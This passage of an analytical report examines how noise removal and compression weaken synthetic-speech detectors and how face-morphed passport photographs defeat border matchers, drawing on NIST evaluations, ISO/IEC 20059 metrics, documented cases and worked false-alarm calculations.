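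Noise also harms matching, so raw audio isn't always the better choice. *A Framework for Robust Speaker Verification in Highly Noisy Environments* (2025) notes that cleaning a noisy recording often fails to improve matching, and proposes using the noisy and cleaned versions together. Gautam prefers to match the raw audio and use the cleaned version only to transcribe the call.

### Noise removal and synthetic speech

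A bank that verifies customers by voice must also detect synthetic speech. In *Spoofing Detection Goes Noisy*, Hanilçi, Kinnunen and colleagues (2016) tested how noise affects this detection. They used recordings from the first ASVspoof challenge, a 2015 public competition to detect fake voices. They trained their detectors on clean speech, then added hiss, chatter or car noise to the test recordings at three levels.

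The detector that did best on clean speech had an equal error rate of 0.15%, which rose to 37.6% when hiss was added at a hundredth of the power of the speech. The researchers then tried several standard methods of removing noise before detection, with the noise as strong as the speech. These almost never helped, apart from a slight improvement for one type of detector in hiss. The researchers suspect that noise removal adds distortions that mask the traces of synthesis.

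Those detectors are long out of date, but newer ones show a similar weakness. *Can Current Detectors Catch Face-to-Voice Deepfake Attacks?* (Nguyen, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2025) tested four neural networks on speech that software had generated from a photograph of a person's face, with no recording of the voice. Earlier work found that such speech passed a commercial voice login in about 30% of attempts on average. The paper tested clean, noisy and denoised versions of each sample, and the detectors often did worse on denoised speech than on noisy speech. One detector, TCM, had an equal error rate of 15.0% in the main results, after further training, but 32.4% on denoised audio.

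The researchers think the denoising program may have removed details that some detectors need. They used artificial noise and a general-purpose denoising program rather than the software built into phones or call services, so the effect on real calls could be larger or smaller.

Noise removal can also cause detection software to label genuine speech as fake. In *AUDDT*, Zhu, Guimarães and colleagues (2025) tested a widely used detector on 31 public collections of recordings. It was more than 90% accurate on the older ASVspoof collections. But it labelled as fake 82% of the genuine recordings in a collection of enhanced speech, and 98% of the recordings in another collection, where software had rebuilt real speech without changing the words or the speaker.

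The 82% figure may be too high for ordinary calls. The programs that enhanced those recordings were research models for restoring damaged speech, and several of them generate new sound instead of only filtering out noise. They probably alter a voice more than an ordinary call does. The researchers also used one fixed threshold, and a better one might remove part of the error. They name noise removal in video calls as a likely cause of false alarms, but did not test it.

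### Compressed calls and the ASVspoof 5 results

Calls are also compressed, and the evidence on compression is better. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024) describes the fifth edition of the challenge, which used recordings from many more speakers, in more varied conditions, than earlier editions. The attacks badly compromised the organisers' baseline detectors, but competitors' entries did much better. Both the genuine and the fake recordings included compressed versions, so the results show how a phone line or call service might affect detection.

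*ASASVIcomtech* (2024) describes an entry that had an equal error rate of 1.17% on uncompressed speech. The entry did much worse on speech limited to the narrow frequency range of a traditional phone call, and on speech compressed with both MP3 and a neural codec, which uses AI to rebuild the sound.

By October 2026, detectors handled compression more evenly. *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* (2026) reports an equal error rate of 3.60% on the whole ASVspoof 5 test. The rate stayed between 2.88% and 3.49% for most types of compression and reached 4.48% for the heaviest. This detector's error rate varied much more with the program that generated the fake voice, from 0.48% for the easiest to detect to 7.74% for the hardest.

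Compression and noise removal alter speech in different ways, so a detector that copes with one may still fail on the other. Tests of noise are less common, and *Toward Noise-Aware Audio Deepfake Detection* (2025) reports that systematic evaluations of how well detectors withstand it are scarce.

### Training on processed samples

The most obvious remedy is to include filtered examples in the detector's training data. Concas and colleagues recommend this for beauty filters but did not try it. Libourel and colleagues doubt this would be enough, because people create new filters every day and a detector may not recognise those it wasn't trained on. They recommend a separate program that detects filters.

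The measured results are for voice, and they support both views. Nguyen and colleagues continued training their four detectors on a mix of clean, noisy and denoised recordings, including about 4,200 examples of the new fake speech. They then tested the detectors on new speakers and on fake speech from a different generator not used in this training.

| Detector | Equal error rate before | Equal error rate after | Accuracy on the other generator |
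|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST | 16.3% | 0.3% | Stable |
| Ren and colleagues' detector | 27.1% | 0.2% | Improved |
| Sun and colleagues' detector | 56.6% | 0.4% | Fell from 38.7% to 3.9% |
| TCM | 43.3% | 15.0% | Fell by nearly 10% |

TCM still missed 172 of 687 fakes, according to the researchers' table, although they describe it as nearly perfect. The other three made impressive gains, but the training added a new kind of fake and new sound conditions at the same time, so the results can't show how much the denoised samples contributed. Only the detector that Ren and colleagues designed to ignore differences between collections improved at detecting fakes from the other generator.

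*Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) tested a related remedy, adding speech rebuilt by a neural codec to the training data. The average error across seven neural codecs fell from 23.5% to 19.2% on one collection and from 41.9% to 30.4% on another. But on the first collection, the error rose from 8.3% to 9.3% for uncompressed speech, and it also rose for speech with ordinary compression at all four data rates tested.

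The detectors apparently learned from this training to associate codec artifacts with fake speech, which would make them more likely to reject a genuine caller on a compressed line. A developer could make the same mistake with beauty filters by adding filtered deepfakes to the training data without adding filtered genuine faces. The detector might then learn to treat a filter as a sign of fraud.

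### Combining detectors and using noise removal for defence

Combining detectors that make different mistakes can reduce errors. AlexNet and VGG19 reacted to smoothing in opposite ways, and Concas and colleagues suggest combining detectors that specialise in filtered and unfiltered faces, but did not measure the effect. Hanilçi and colleagues tested combinations of voice detectors on clean speech and in nine noisy conditions. The best single detector had an average error of 14.9%, and averaging the scores of all eight reduced this to 11.1%. A weighted average reduced it to 8.8%, but the researchers chose the weights using the same recordings, so that figure is probably optimistic.

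In the final test, combining detectors cut errors on clean speech by 88% for types of fake in their training data, but by only 28% for new types.

Husseini, who also worked on the EURECOM study, proposes in *Face Authentication in the Deepfake Era* to avoid the filter altogether by detecting deepfakes in raw camera data.

Noise removal can help detect fake speech. In *Amplifying Artifacts with Speech Enhancement in Voice Anti-spoofing*, Trachu, Lertpetchpun and Chuangsuwanich (2025) reasoned that if enhancement removes traces of synthesis, the removed part must contain them. They added noise to each recording, ran an enhancement program on it, isolated what the program had removed, and added an amplified copy of that to the original recording. They then trained detectors on the result. With one detector, RawNet2, the equal error rate fell from 4.83% to 2.68% on ASVspoof 2019 data and from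 8.10% to 6.88% on the 2021 data, which includes compressed speech.

The method improved results in 17 of the 18 combinations of detector, enhancement program and data that the researchers tried, but it depended on the added noise. When they ran the enhancement program on the recordings without first adding noise, all three detectors did worse on the 2021 data than with no enhancement, and RawNet2's error rate rose from 8.10% to 10.46%.

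## How can one passport photograph match two people?

A morph, unlike a retouched photograph of one person, blends the faces of two or more people, and each of them may be able to use a passport that carries it. Software that blends faces is widely available and takes little skill to use, according to Ngan and Grother (2025) in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B*, NIST's guidance for passport and border agencies.

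### The magic passport

One passport photograph can match two people if it blends their faces. *The Magic Passport* (Ferrara, Franco and Maltoni, 2014) gave the first academic description of the problem, introducing it with a story about a wanted criminal who can't use his own passport and turns to a friend for help. *Morph Creation and Vulnerability of Face Recognition Systems to Morphing* (Ferrara and Franco, 2022) describes the scheme more formally. An accomplice with no criminal record applies for a passport in his own name, using a photograph that blends his face with the criminal's. The criminal then uses the passport to travel.

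The same group had shown in 2013 that altered photographs can make matchers reject the right person. The 2014 work showed that matchers can also accept the wrong person. According to the University of Bologna's *Face Morphing*, it was the first demonstration that automatic matchers are very vulnerable to pictures that mix two people's faces. *Signal-level Fusion for Indexing and Retrieval of Facial Biometric Data* (2021) also credits the group with showing that some countries' procedures for issuing passports allow an applicant to submit a morph.

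The scheme works only if the official who takes the application believes the picture shows the applicant and the matcher at the border later accepts it as a picture of the criminal. People are bad at spotting the fraud at either point. David Robertson of the University of Strathclyde found that untrained observers accepted just over two-thirds of evenly blended morphs as pictures of the fraudster, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric face morph attack detection breakthroughs offer border security hope*. Teaching them about morphs improved the result by only 10 percent, and other studies found that people who check faces for a living do no better.

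### Why both people pass the threshold

A border gate must recognise a traveller whose passport photograph is nine years old, so it can't require a near-perfect score. In *FRVT MORPH*, Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka (2022) plotted a matcher's scores and found that the scores for morphs fall between those for pairs of the same person and those for pairs of different people, and that some exceed the threshold.

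The invented matcher from the earlier example has average scores of 0.70 for the same person and 0.20 for different people, with a threshold of 0.50. If it measures the angle between two templates, as many matchers do, a morph of two people can score above the threshold and match both, even though the midpoint between the averages is only 0.45.

Suppose the two people's templates are *a* and *b*, both scaled to a length of 1, and the morph's template points exactly halfway between them. The morph's template is then (*a* + *b*) divided by the length of *a* + *b*. Since the two people score 0.20 with each other, that length is √(2 + 2 × 0.20), or about 1.55. A new picture of the first person scores 0.70 with *a* and 0.20 with *b*, so its score with the morph is (0.70 + 0.20) / 1.55, or about 0.58. The second person gets the same score by the same calculation, so both pass.

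If scores vary around these averages as before, with a standard deviation of 0.08, each person passes about 84% of the time. If the two people's scores vary independently, both pass with about 71% of morphs. A stranger using someone else's unaltered passport passes 0.009% of the time. Real matchers don't place a morph exactly halfway between two people, so these figures illustrate the mechanism but don't estimate how often it succeeds.

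### Why the passport is genuine

The issuing country stores the photograph in the passport's chip and digitally signs the data. A border gate can use the signature to confirm that the country issued the data and that nobody has changed it since. In this scheme, the applicant changes the photograph before the country signs it, so the signature is valid.

Ferrara and Franco call the resulting document "perfectly regular", and Ngan and Grother call it a "fraudulently obtained genuine" document. The fraud is in deceiving the official who issues it, so the document passes the optical and electronic checks at the gate, and better methods of spotting forged passports don't help.

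### Measuring a matcher's vulnerability

The usual measure is the share of morphs that match everyone who contributed to them. Researchers call it the mated morph presentation match rate, or MMPMR. For each morph, they take the lowest of the contributors' scores and check whether it exceeds the threshold:

MMPMR = (number of morphs whose lowest contributor score exceeds the threshold) / (number of morphs tested)

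The table applies this to three invented morphs of two people each.

| Morph | First person's score | Second person's score | Lowest score | Counts at a threshold of 0.50? | Counts at 0.58? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.60 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.44 | 0.44 | No | No |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.53 | Yes | No |

The MMPMR is 67% (two of three morphs) at a threshold of 0.50 and 33% at 0.58. Morph 2 has a higher average score than morph 3, but it doesn't count toward the rate because only one of its two people could use the passport.

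In its ongoing evaluation, *FATE MORPH*, NIST sets each matcher's threshold to accept one in 10,000 pairs of different people, and reports the MMPMR beside the matcher's false non-match rate on ordinary photographs. NIST compares each morph with new pictures of the contributors, not the ones used to make it, as Grother confirmed in a log of conference questions published by NIST (2022). Using the original pictures would probably make the matchers look more vulnerable than they are.

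### What ISO/IEC 20059 adds

The MMPMR is calculated for one matcher. But a traveller with a morphed passport photograph may encounter different matchers at different airports, and a gate's camera usually takes several pictures of him. Matteo Ferrara told a NIST conference in 2022 that vendors have their own ways of choosing which picture to compare.

*Morphing Attack Potential* (2022) introduced a measure that accounts for both the number of attempts and the number of matchers. The researchers used 5,748 high-quality morphs made from pictures of 150 people. Of these, 2,045 were digital files and 3,703 had been printed and scanned. They compared each morph with ten gate pictures of each contributor on four matchers. The resulting table shows the share of morphs that matched each contributor in at least a given number of attempts, on at least a given number of matchers.

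Suppose that the three morphs above are tested on two matchers, with ten attempts per person. A morph's score on each matcher is the number of successful attempts by whichever of the two people matches less often. Morph 1 scores nine on the first matcher and seven on the second, morph 2 scores two and zero, and morph 3 scores six and zero.

| Attempts that both people pass | On at least one matcher | On both matchers |
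|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 10 | 100% | 33% |
| At least 5 of 10 | 67% | 33% |
| At least 8 of 10 | 33% | 0% |

The top left number shows how many morphs could ever work somewhere, and the numbers towards the bottom right show how many work reliably. Morph 1 is the most dangerous because the people using it don't need to know which matcher the airport uses.

This measure is now part of ISO/IEC 20059, a standard for testing how well biometric systems resist morphs. The first edition, published in August 2025 (ISO, 2025), covers face, iris and finger images. It defines which manipulations of a sample count as a "multiple identity attack", in which one record matches several people. NIST had already changed some terms in its reports in June 2025 to match the final draft.

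A common method makes results easier to compare, but the results still depend on which morphs a laboratory uses. Ngan and Grother note that matchers differ in how sensitive they are to morphs from different programs, so a low figure on one collection of morphs may not hold for another.

### Documented cases

According to Busch (2023) in *Morphing Attack Detection*, German activists obtained an authentic German passport in September 2018 with a photograph that blended, or morphed, a member of their group with Federica Mogherini, then the European Union's foreign policy chief. The case showed that a passport office could accept a morphed photograph. It is little evidence about border checks, since the activists wanted to make a point, not to get Mogherini across a border.

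Criminals used the method in Slovenia from about 2020. According to Biometric Update's *Bias and morphing remain challenges in face biometrics, but measures are improving* (2022), Matjaž Torkar of the country's interior ministry described passengers who got through automatic gates with morphed Slovenian passports until an alert Polish border guard caught one. The passengers had paid 15,000 to 30,000 euros and wanted to claim refugee status in Canada. Busch's slides report that police at Ljubljana airport detected more than 40 cases in the 12 months to September 2021, and that the travellers were Albanians on a route through Vienna and Warsaw.

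According to the slides, the Albanians applied for the passports, but Torkar's answers in the log from NIST show that the owners were Slovenian citizens. A crime group had looked for citizens who resembled its customers. Investigators obtained two of the passports, found that the fingerprints in the chips matched the real owners, and used this in the prosecution. A fingerprint check at the gate would presumably have exposed the travellers, because only the face had been blended.

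Agencies have disclosed more since then, but the numbers are hard to reconcile:

| Source | What was counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Survey by iMARS, an EU research project, reported in 2024 | Cases found by 20 agencies in 19 countries | None at about half of them, one to five at the rest |
| Poll at a 2025 NIST conference | Incidents seen in 2024 by 112 respondents | Over 200 for ten people, at least 50 for six more |
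| Science Norway, undated | Cases found by border inspectors around Europe | Over 1,000 |

The first row comes from Biometric Update's *iMARS workshop reveals progress and incident growth in face image morphing*, the second from its *EAB examines biometric enrollment integrity protections against face morphing*, and the third from Science Norway's *Manipulated photos enable two people to use the same passport*. The iMARS agencies found at most about 50 cases between them. Ljubljana's airport police alone found almost that many in a year, so the survey evidently missed at least one agency with extensive experience with morphs. The ten people who reported the most incidents in the NIST poll would account for more than 2,000 if each counted different ones, but colleagues may have counted the same cases, and people who deal with morphs are more likely to attend such a conference.

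Some suspected cases can't be confirmed. In *Operational Experiences with Biometric Attack Detection*, Jason Prince of Australia's Department of Home Affairs reported that some selfies sent through the country's visa app appeared to blend the traveller's face into somebody else's head. He wrote that "we cannot be certain", because there was nothing reliable to compare the selfies with. In those cases the suspicious picture was the selfie, not the passport photograph.

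Ngan and Grother call the prevalence of morphs "unknown" and difficult to measure without technical means of detecting them. The known cases emerged from ordinary border and immigration work, and people rather than software found most of those in the iMARS survey. Morphs that escape detection are not counted. A rise in detections is also ambiguous. At a 2019 conference held by Frontex, the EU's border agency, a European Commission official said that detections of false identities had risen by 25% that year. He attributed the rise both to better checks and to new methods of falsification, including morphing, but gave no separate figure for morphs (Frontex, *International Conference on Biometrics for Borders*, 2020).

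### Better matchers, much the same weakness

Matchers have become much more accurate since 2014, but they are still vulnerable to morphs. In May 2026, Ngan presented results for matchers from five leading developers: Cognitec, Idemia, Innovatrics, Neurotechnology and ROC. Over seven years, their miss rates on ordinary photographs had fallen markedly, while their vulnerability to morphs had fallen little if at all, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection*.

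A likely reason is that much of the progress has been in recognising people despite changes in their appearance. Long-term ageing is still one of the main causes of face recognition errors, along with very poor pictures and children's faces, according to slides that NIST presented in 2025. Matchers at border gates have to tolerate ageing and poor lighting, and that tolerance helps morphs to match. The International Electrotechnical Commission, a standards body, makes the same point in SecurityWorldMarket's *New standard to combat AI ID morphing attacks* (2025).

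Suppose the developers of the invented matcher train it to handle ageing better, so that the average score for two pictures of the same person rises from 0.70 to 0.85. The average for strangers stays at 0.20. With the threshold still at 0.50, the share of honest travellers the matcher rejects falls from 0.6% to almost zero. But the average score of a morph also rises, from 0.58 to 0.68, and the share of morphs that match both people rises from 71% to 97%.

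With the better matcher, the border agency could instead raise the threshold to 0.65. It would still reject 0.6% of honest travellers, but only about 40% of morphs would match both people. NIST's measure can't show this benefit, because NIST sets the threshold by the false match rate and would leave it at 0.50. The lack of progress in NIST's results therefore applies to agencies that use better matchers to reject fewer travellers, as most of them probably want to do at busy airports.

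The 2022 slides by Ngan and colleagues show the trade-off in real matchers, all at a false match rate of one in 10,000.

| Matcher | Morphs that match both people | Ordinary same-person pairs missed |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary matcher | 39% | 1.2% |
| Cybercore | 24% | Under 1% |
| Tinkoff | 11% | 2.4% |
| A matcher designed to resist morphs | 4.8% | 11.2% |

The matcher designed to resist morphs would turn away 1,120 of 10,000 honest travellers, compared with 120 for the ordinary one. Unless morphs were very common, it would create far more work for border guards than it saved. However, Cybercore's matcher did better than the ordinary one in both columns. More accurate matchers tend to be more vulnerable to morphs, but a developer can improve accuracy or resistance without sacrificing the other.

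Annalisa Franco, who co-wrote the 2014 paper, is somewhat more hopeful. Biometric Update reported in the same month as NIST's finding that her early results with the measure in ISO/IEC 20059 indicate that face recognition systems are getting better at dealing with morphs, although the morphs are improving too. The article gives no figures, so it isn't clear whether her results contradict NIST's or come from different matchers and morphs.

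Ngan hopes that developers will work on telling identical twins apart, in which case "the morphing problem may naturally go away". A matcher that could do this would have to give low scores to extremely similar faces that don't belong to the same person, such as a morph and one of its contributors. This is difficult because a person's face after ten years may differ more from their passport photograph than their twin's face does today.

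For the same reason, an unusually low score is poor evidence of a morph. Ngan and Grother suggest that investigators look for scores between those typical of two photographs of the same person and those typical of photographs of different people, but warn that ageing, injury, plastic surgery or a poor picture can also produce them. Many countries issue passports that are valid for ten years, so plenty of honest travellers have such scores because they have aged.

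### A photograph with an unknown history

Where applicants supply their own photographs, morphed and retouched pictures can both be accepted because the passport office doesn't know what was done to them beforehand. Ngan and Grother say that morphs are a threat wherever users submit photographs whose "digital history is unknown", and the same applies to ordinary retouching.

Some agencies in the iMARS survey had recorded more than 100 cases of other kinds of image manipulation, but none had recorded more than five morphs. A passport office that looks for altered photographs should therefore expect that most of those it finds will not be morphs.

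Taking the photograph at the passport office would stop applicants from submitting morphs or retouched pictures, and Ferrara and Franco consider it the most effective solution. In 2022 they thought it very unlikely that every country would adopt it. Taking photographs in the office also would not affect passports already in circulation, and a morph that an office accepts in December 2026 could remain in use until 2036.

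## Can software detect a morphed photograph, and does retouching get in its way?

Software can find many of the morphs that people miss. But morphs are probably so rare that almost every photograph the software flags will be genuine. Retouching may add to these false alarms, although the direct evidence comes from one small experiment.

### Examining one photograph or comparing two

A single-image detector examines the suspect photograph alone. Developers train it on genuine pictures and morphs to recognise the traces that blending software leaves. A passport office can use it on a first application, when it has no other picture of the applicant.

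A differential detector compares the suspect photograph with a second one the agency trusts, such as a picture a border gate has just taken. Developers usually build these detectors on face recognition technology, according to Ngan and Grother, so the detectors compare the identities in the two pictures instead of looking for signs of editing.

This is why differential detectors work better on unfamiliar morphs. The traces in a picture depend on the program that made it, so a detector trained on one program may miss the traces left by another. However, a morph that resembles two people can't fully match either of them, whichever program made it. With the invented matcher from the earlier example, a traveller scores 0.70 on average against a genuine photograph of himself and 0.58 against a morph.

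That gap is small compared with the ordinary variation in scores. A detector that used only this score and flagged 1% of honest travellers would catch about 20% of morphs. Real differential detectors do much better, presumably because they use more of the information in the two templates.

They also depend on the second picture being genuine. If a person's old passport and renewal application carry the same morph, the two photographs will match and the comparison will not reveal the morph.

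### NIST's results since 2020

NIST has tested morph detectors since 2018 on pictures their developers have not seen. Some of the morphs are crude, and others have few or no visible traces. The table gives the main published results.

| Date | Type of detector | Share of morphs caught |
|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | Single-image, nearly all results | Under 12% |
| August 2025 | Best single-image, familiar morphing software | Up to 100% |
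| August 2025 | Best single-image, unfamiliar morphing software | Can fall well below 40% |
| August 2025 | Best differential | 72% to 90%, depending on the morphs |
| May 2026 | A leading differential detector | About 72% |

The 100% figure and the 2020 and 2026 figures apply when the detector wrongly flags one genuine photograph in 100. NIST did not state the false-alarm rate for its other 2025 figures.

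Ngan, Grother and colleagues (2020) found one exception in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 4*. A detector from the University of Bologna missed only 5% of morphs made with the university's own software, but this is weak evidence of how it would do against a criminal who used something else. Differential detectors were also poor at that false-alarm rate in 2020, though one missed no more than 16% of morphs when the researchers let it flag one genuine photograph in ten.

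Single-image detectors still have trouble with new kinds of morph, Mei Ngan of NIST told the European Association for Biometrics' online *Face Morphing Workshop* in May 2026. NIST had recently added morphs from two methods based on diffusion models, a type of image-generating AI. Biometric Update reported that Ngan considered the best detectors very close to practical use and gave the 72% figure as her example.

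### One million renewals

Suppose a passport office receives a million renewal applications, and 100 of them contain morphs. The 100 is an assumption, because nobody knows how common morphs are. Suppose the office also has a trusted earlier picture of every applicant, so it can use the differential detector from Ngan's example.

The detector catches 72 of the 100 morphs. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 genuine photographs, or 9,999. Officials would investigate about 139 honest applicants for every morph they found, and would still issue 28 passports with morphs in them.

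The ratio depends heavily on the assumed number of morphs. With 1,000 morphs in the million, there would be about 14 false alarms for each morph found, and with ten there would be about 1,400.

The office can also move the threshold, and the next table shows the likely trade-off. Only the one-in-100 row uses a published result. The other rows assume that the scores of morphs and genuine photographs form two bell curves of equal width. Real scores may not fit this pattern.

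| Genuine photographs flagged | Morphs caught, of 100 | False alarms | False alarms per morph caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 95 | 99,990 | About 1,050 |
| 1 in 100 | 72 | 9,999 | 139 |
| 3 in 1,000 | 56 | 3,000 | 54 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 43 | 1,000 | 23 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 21 | 100 | 5 |

Ngan and Grother suggest that an office with a low risk of fraud could choose the detector's threshold based on how many photographs its staff can review. If reviewers can handle 12 a day, or 3,000 in a working year of 250 days, the office would set the detector to flag about three genuine photographs in 1,000, the rate NIST now uses in its main table of results. At that setting, the office would probably catch little more than half of the morphs. That could still be worthwhile, since it might catch almost none without a detector.

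In October 2025, Biometric Update reported that the best detectors were approaching error rates of 2% for both missed morphs and false alarms on low-quality morphs, a level that experts consider workable. In the example, a detector with 2% error rates would catch 98 morphs and raise about 20,000 false alarms. Whether that is workable depends on how easily the office can resolve each alarm.

Border gates have less time to resolve false alarms, each of which sends an honest traveller to an officer. Most travellers are honest. Ngan and Grother describe two ways an airport could compensate. It could make the face matcher slightly less strict, which would reject fewer honest travellers but also accept more impostors. It could also skip morph detection for passports from countries that take the photographs themselves. Where the risk of fraud is higher, they suggest a lower detection threshold.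 A remote service could, for example, ask everyone the detector flags to enrol in person, provided that they can easily reach an office.

To follow this advice, an agency needs to estimate how many morphs it receives, which is difficult without a detector. Ngan's proposal to run detectors "behind the scenes" would help. The agency would investigate flagged cases afterwards, without delaying anybody. If it confirmed 36 morphs with a detector that catches 72%, it could estimate that it had received about 50. The estimate would be rough, because real morphs may be harder or easier to detect than NIST's.

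### Searching all the stored photographs

Many passport offices already search their databases for applicants who hold a second passport under another name. The same search can reveal a morph. When an honest person renews a passport, the search should return that person's earlier photographs with very high scores. If the submitted photograph is a morph, the search should return photographs of the applicant, the other person, or both, with scores that are high but lower than usual.

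Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka (2022), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 4A*, tested this idea on a database of 1.6 million people. They blended photographs of pairs of people with the same sex and birthplace and similar ages. Of 40,799 morphs, they kept the 21,393 that matched both contributors on every matcher they tried. They then ran searches with eight face recognition algorithms and trained a small neural network to recognise morphs from the two highest scores in each search. The table gives the best results.

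| Earlier photographs in the database | Morphs caught at 1 false alarm in 1,000 | Morphs caught at 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Several of the applicant | 83% | 98% |
| One of the applicant and one of the other person | 74% | 92% |
| One of the applicant, none of the other person | 65% | 77% |

In the million-renewal example, the strictest setting with several earlier photographs would catch 83 morphs and raise about 1,000 false alarms, or 12 for each morph found, compared with 139. The method is weakest when only the applicant is in the database, probably because a single reduced score looks much like the score of an honest person who has aged.

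The search is almost useless for first-time applicants. Ngan and Grother explain in their 2025 guidance that it could find the other person in the morph if they are in the database. But in the 2022 study's tests of applicants with no earlier photograph, the best result was catching 0.2% of morphs while wrongly flagging one in 1,000 genuine photographs. The software was only about twice as likely to flag a morph as a genuine one.

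The renewal results are probably optimistic for an office that accepts pictures from applicants. Officials had taken all the original photographs in immigration offices, with dedicated cameras and lighting, so no applicant had retouched them. NIST also developed the method itself, and *A Methodology for Detecting Face Morphing Using One-to-Many Face Recognition Algorithms*, by Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka, presents it as an invention that NIST offers for licensing.

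### Investigating a flagged photograph

The 2022 study describes morph detection only with human review. Ngan and Grother outline a possible review procedure for each type of detector.

When a single-image detector flags an application, the reviewer first inspects the picture for visible traces of blending. If the applicant sent a digital file, the reviewer also checks its metadata, such as the date and the software used, against the applicant's claims, though a careful attacker would have edited it. For a renewal, the reviewer can retrieve the applicant's earlier photographs, compare each with the new one using a matcher and a differential detector, and search the whole database. Finally, the reviewer rejects the application, keeps the documents as possible evidence and asks for a new photograph, preferably taken at a trusted site.

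Visual inspection is probably the weakest step, given how little training helps people to spot morphs.

When a differential detector flags a traveller at a border, officers can take the person aside and capture a new, high-quality picture to compare with the passport photograph and the picture from the gate. The two pictures taken that day should match each other best. The passport photograph should match the new picture better than it matches the gate picture, because the new one is of higher quality.

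With the invented matcher, an honest traveller's passport photograph might score 0.66 against the gate picture and 0.70 against the new one, while the gate picture and the new one score 0.90 against each other. For a morph, the three scores might be 0.55, 0.58 and 0.90. Ngan and Grother consider it possible evidence of a morph if the passport photograph still matches the new picture unusually badly and the passport is much less than ten years old.

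A passport photograph with a strongly reshaped face could produce the same pattern, since reshaping also lowers match scores. As in the Slovenian cases, a fingerprint stored in the passport could show which explanation is correct, and Ngan and Grother recommend using one where available.

Ngan and Grother also suggest combining checks and requiring stronger action only when they agree. If two checks each caught 72% of morphs and flagged 1% of genuine photographs, and their errors were independent, both would flag 52 of the 100 morphs but only about 100 genuine photographs, or about two false alarms for each morph caught. But the errors of real checks are unlikely to be independent, because a reshaped face or many years of ageing could set off several checks at once.

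### Touch-up, printing and scanning

Morphs often contain visible flaws where the two faces don't fit together. Ngan and Grother state that retouching a morph, or printing and scanning it, can partly or completely remove these flaws. They show an example but don't measure how much harder this makes it for software to detect the morph.

The 2020 NIST study measured the effect of printing and scanning, using both morphs and genuine photographs. Most of the detectors missed few of the scanned morphs, but only because they flagged nearly everything, including the genuine pictures. They had apparently learned to associate the marks of scanning with morphing. By contrast, the Bologna detector's miss rate rose by 49% on morphs it had caught as digital files. The study's summary doesn't make clear whether this means 49 percentage points or a smaller, relative increase.

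These results are more than six years old, and detectors have improved since. But printing and scanning are routine in countries where people apply by post, so a detector that can't handle scans is of little use there. In *State of the Art in Biometrics*, Grother, Ngan and Watson advise agencies to require high-resolution digital photographs instead of printed ones. They also describe detection from a single image as "impossible when attacker covers tracks".

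In the 2020 tests, some single-image detectors were more accurate overall on higher-resolution pictures. But at a fixed threshold, higher resolution meant fewer false alarms and more missed morphs. An office that set its threshold using high-resolution pictures would therefore wrongly flag more applicants whose photographs had been shrunk, for instance by a messaging app.

### Skin smoothing and morph detection

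The September 2025 study by Concas and colleagues appears to be the first to test how beauty filters affect morph detection. The Cagliari team used the same networks, smoothing filter and fixed thresholds as in its deepfake experiment, but trained the networks on a public collection of morphs made from portraits of 102 people. Both networks worked as single-image detectors.

| Test pictures | AlexNet, false alarms | AlexNet, missed morphs | VGG19, false alarms | VGG19, missed morphs |
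|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsmoothed | 25.2% | 30.0% | 18.1% | 20.0% |
| Lightest smoothing | 70.0% | 12.4% | 90.0% | 0.0% |
| Strongest smoothing | 80.0% | 6.9% | 100.0% | 0.0% |

Even the lightest smoothing made VGG19 flag nine in ten genuine portraits as morphs, and it no longer missed any actual morphs. AlexNet changed in the same direction. Both networks treated smoothing as a sign of morphing. With deepfakes, by contrast, smoothing had made VGG19 miss more fakes.

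The researchers nevertheless conclude that the filters "make the morphed images bypass the detectors". Their own table contradicts this, and their description of it correctly notes that both networks missed fewer morphs at every strength of smoothing. The paper does show one morph that AlexNet caught unsmoothed but accepted after light smoothing, so a filter can help an individual morph evade detection even when it makes morphs easier to catch on average.

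A better threshold would not solve the false-alarm problem either. VGG19's equal error rate rose from 19.0% to 42.9% with the lightest smoothing. A passport office that lowered VGG19's sensitivity to avoid flagging honest applicants would lose most of its ability to find morphs.

The worst case for an office is when honest people smooth their portraits and attackers don't. In that case, VGG19's AUC fell to 0.192 at the lightest smoothing setting, meaning it scored a smoothed genuine portrait as more suspicious than an unsmoothed morph about 81% of the time. When only the morphs were smoothed, the AUC was 0.997, so an attacker who used this filter would have been easier to catch.

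All ten false-alarm rates for smoothed pictures are exactly 70%, 80%, 90% or 100%, which suggests that the test used very few genuine portraits, perhaps only ten. If so, VGG19's 90% means nine pictures out of ten, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 56% to nearly 100%. The rates for unsmoothed pictures don't fit a total of ten, so the researchers may have calculated them differently. The jump from 18.1% to 90% is still too large to plausibly be due to chance, but the study can't show how often a working system would flag a smoothed portrait.

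Concas and colleagues call the false alarms "expected and desirable", because a filter is a form of manipulation. This is reasonable for an office that forbids all retouching. But such a detector is not useful to an office that wants to know whether a photograph combines two people's faces. If that office wanted to detect retouching, it could use software built for that purpose.

The study does not conflict with NIST's statement about touch-up. Concas and colleagues smoothed whole faces automatically and measured how software responded, whereas Ngan and Grother describe removing flaws that a person would notice. Concas and colleagues also trained their networks only on unsmoothed pictures. A detector trained on smoothed genuine portraits too might ignore smoothing, but it could then miss morphs whose traces the filter had removed.

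### Could honest retouching help attackers indirectly?

Honest retouching might help attackers even if smoothing doesn't hide a morph. If many harmless pictures set off the detector, officials may raise its threshold or accept pictures it flags, and some morphs will pass too.

The size of this effect depends on how strongly the detector reacts to retouching. Suppose 5% of the million renewal applicants have retouched their photographs and the office can investigate 10,000 flagged pictures a year. Its detector initially performs as before, flagging 1% of unretouched genuine photographs and catching 72 of 100 morphs. The scores follow the same bell curves, and the attackers don't retouch their morphs.

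| Retouched genuine photographs flagged at first | False alarms at first | Morphs caught at first | Morphs caught after the office raises the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, as for other photographs | About 10,000 | 72 | 72 |
| 20% | About 19,500 | 72 | 60 |
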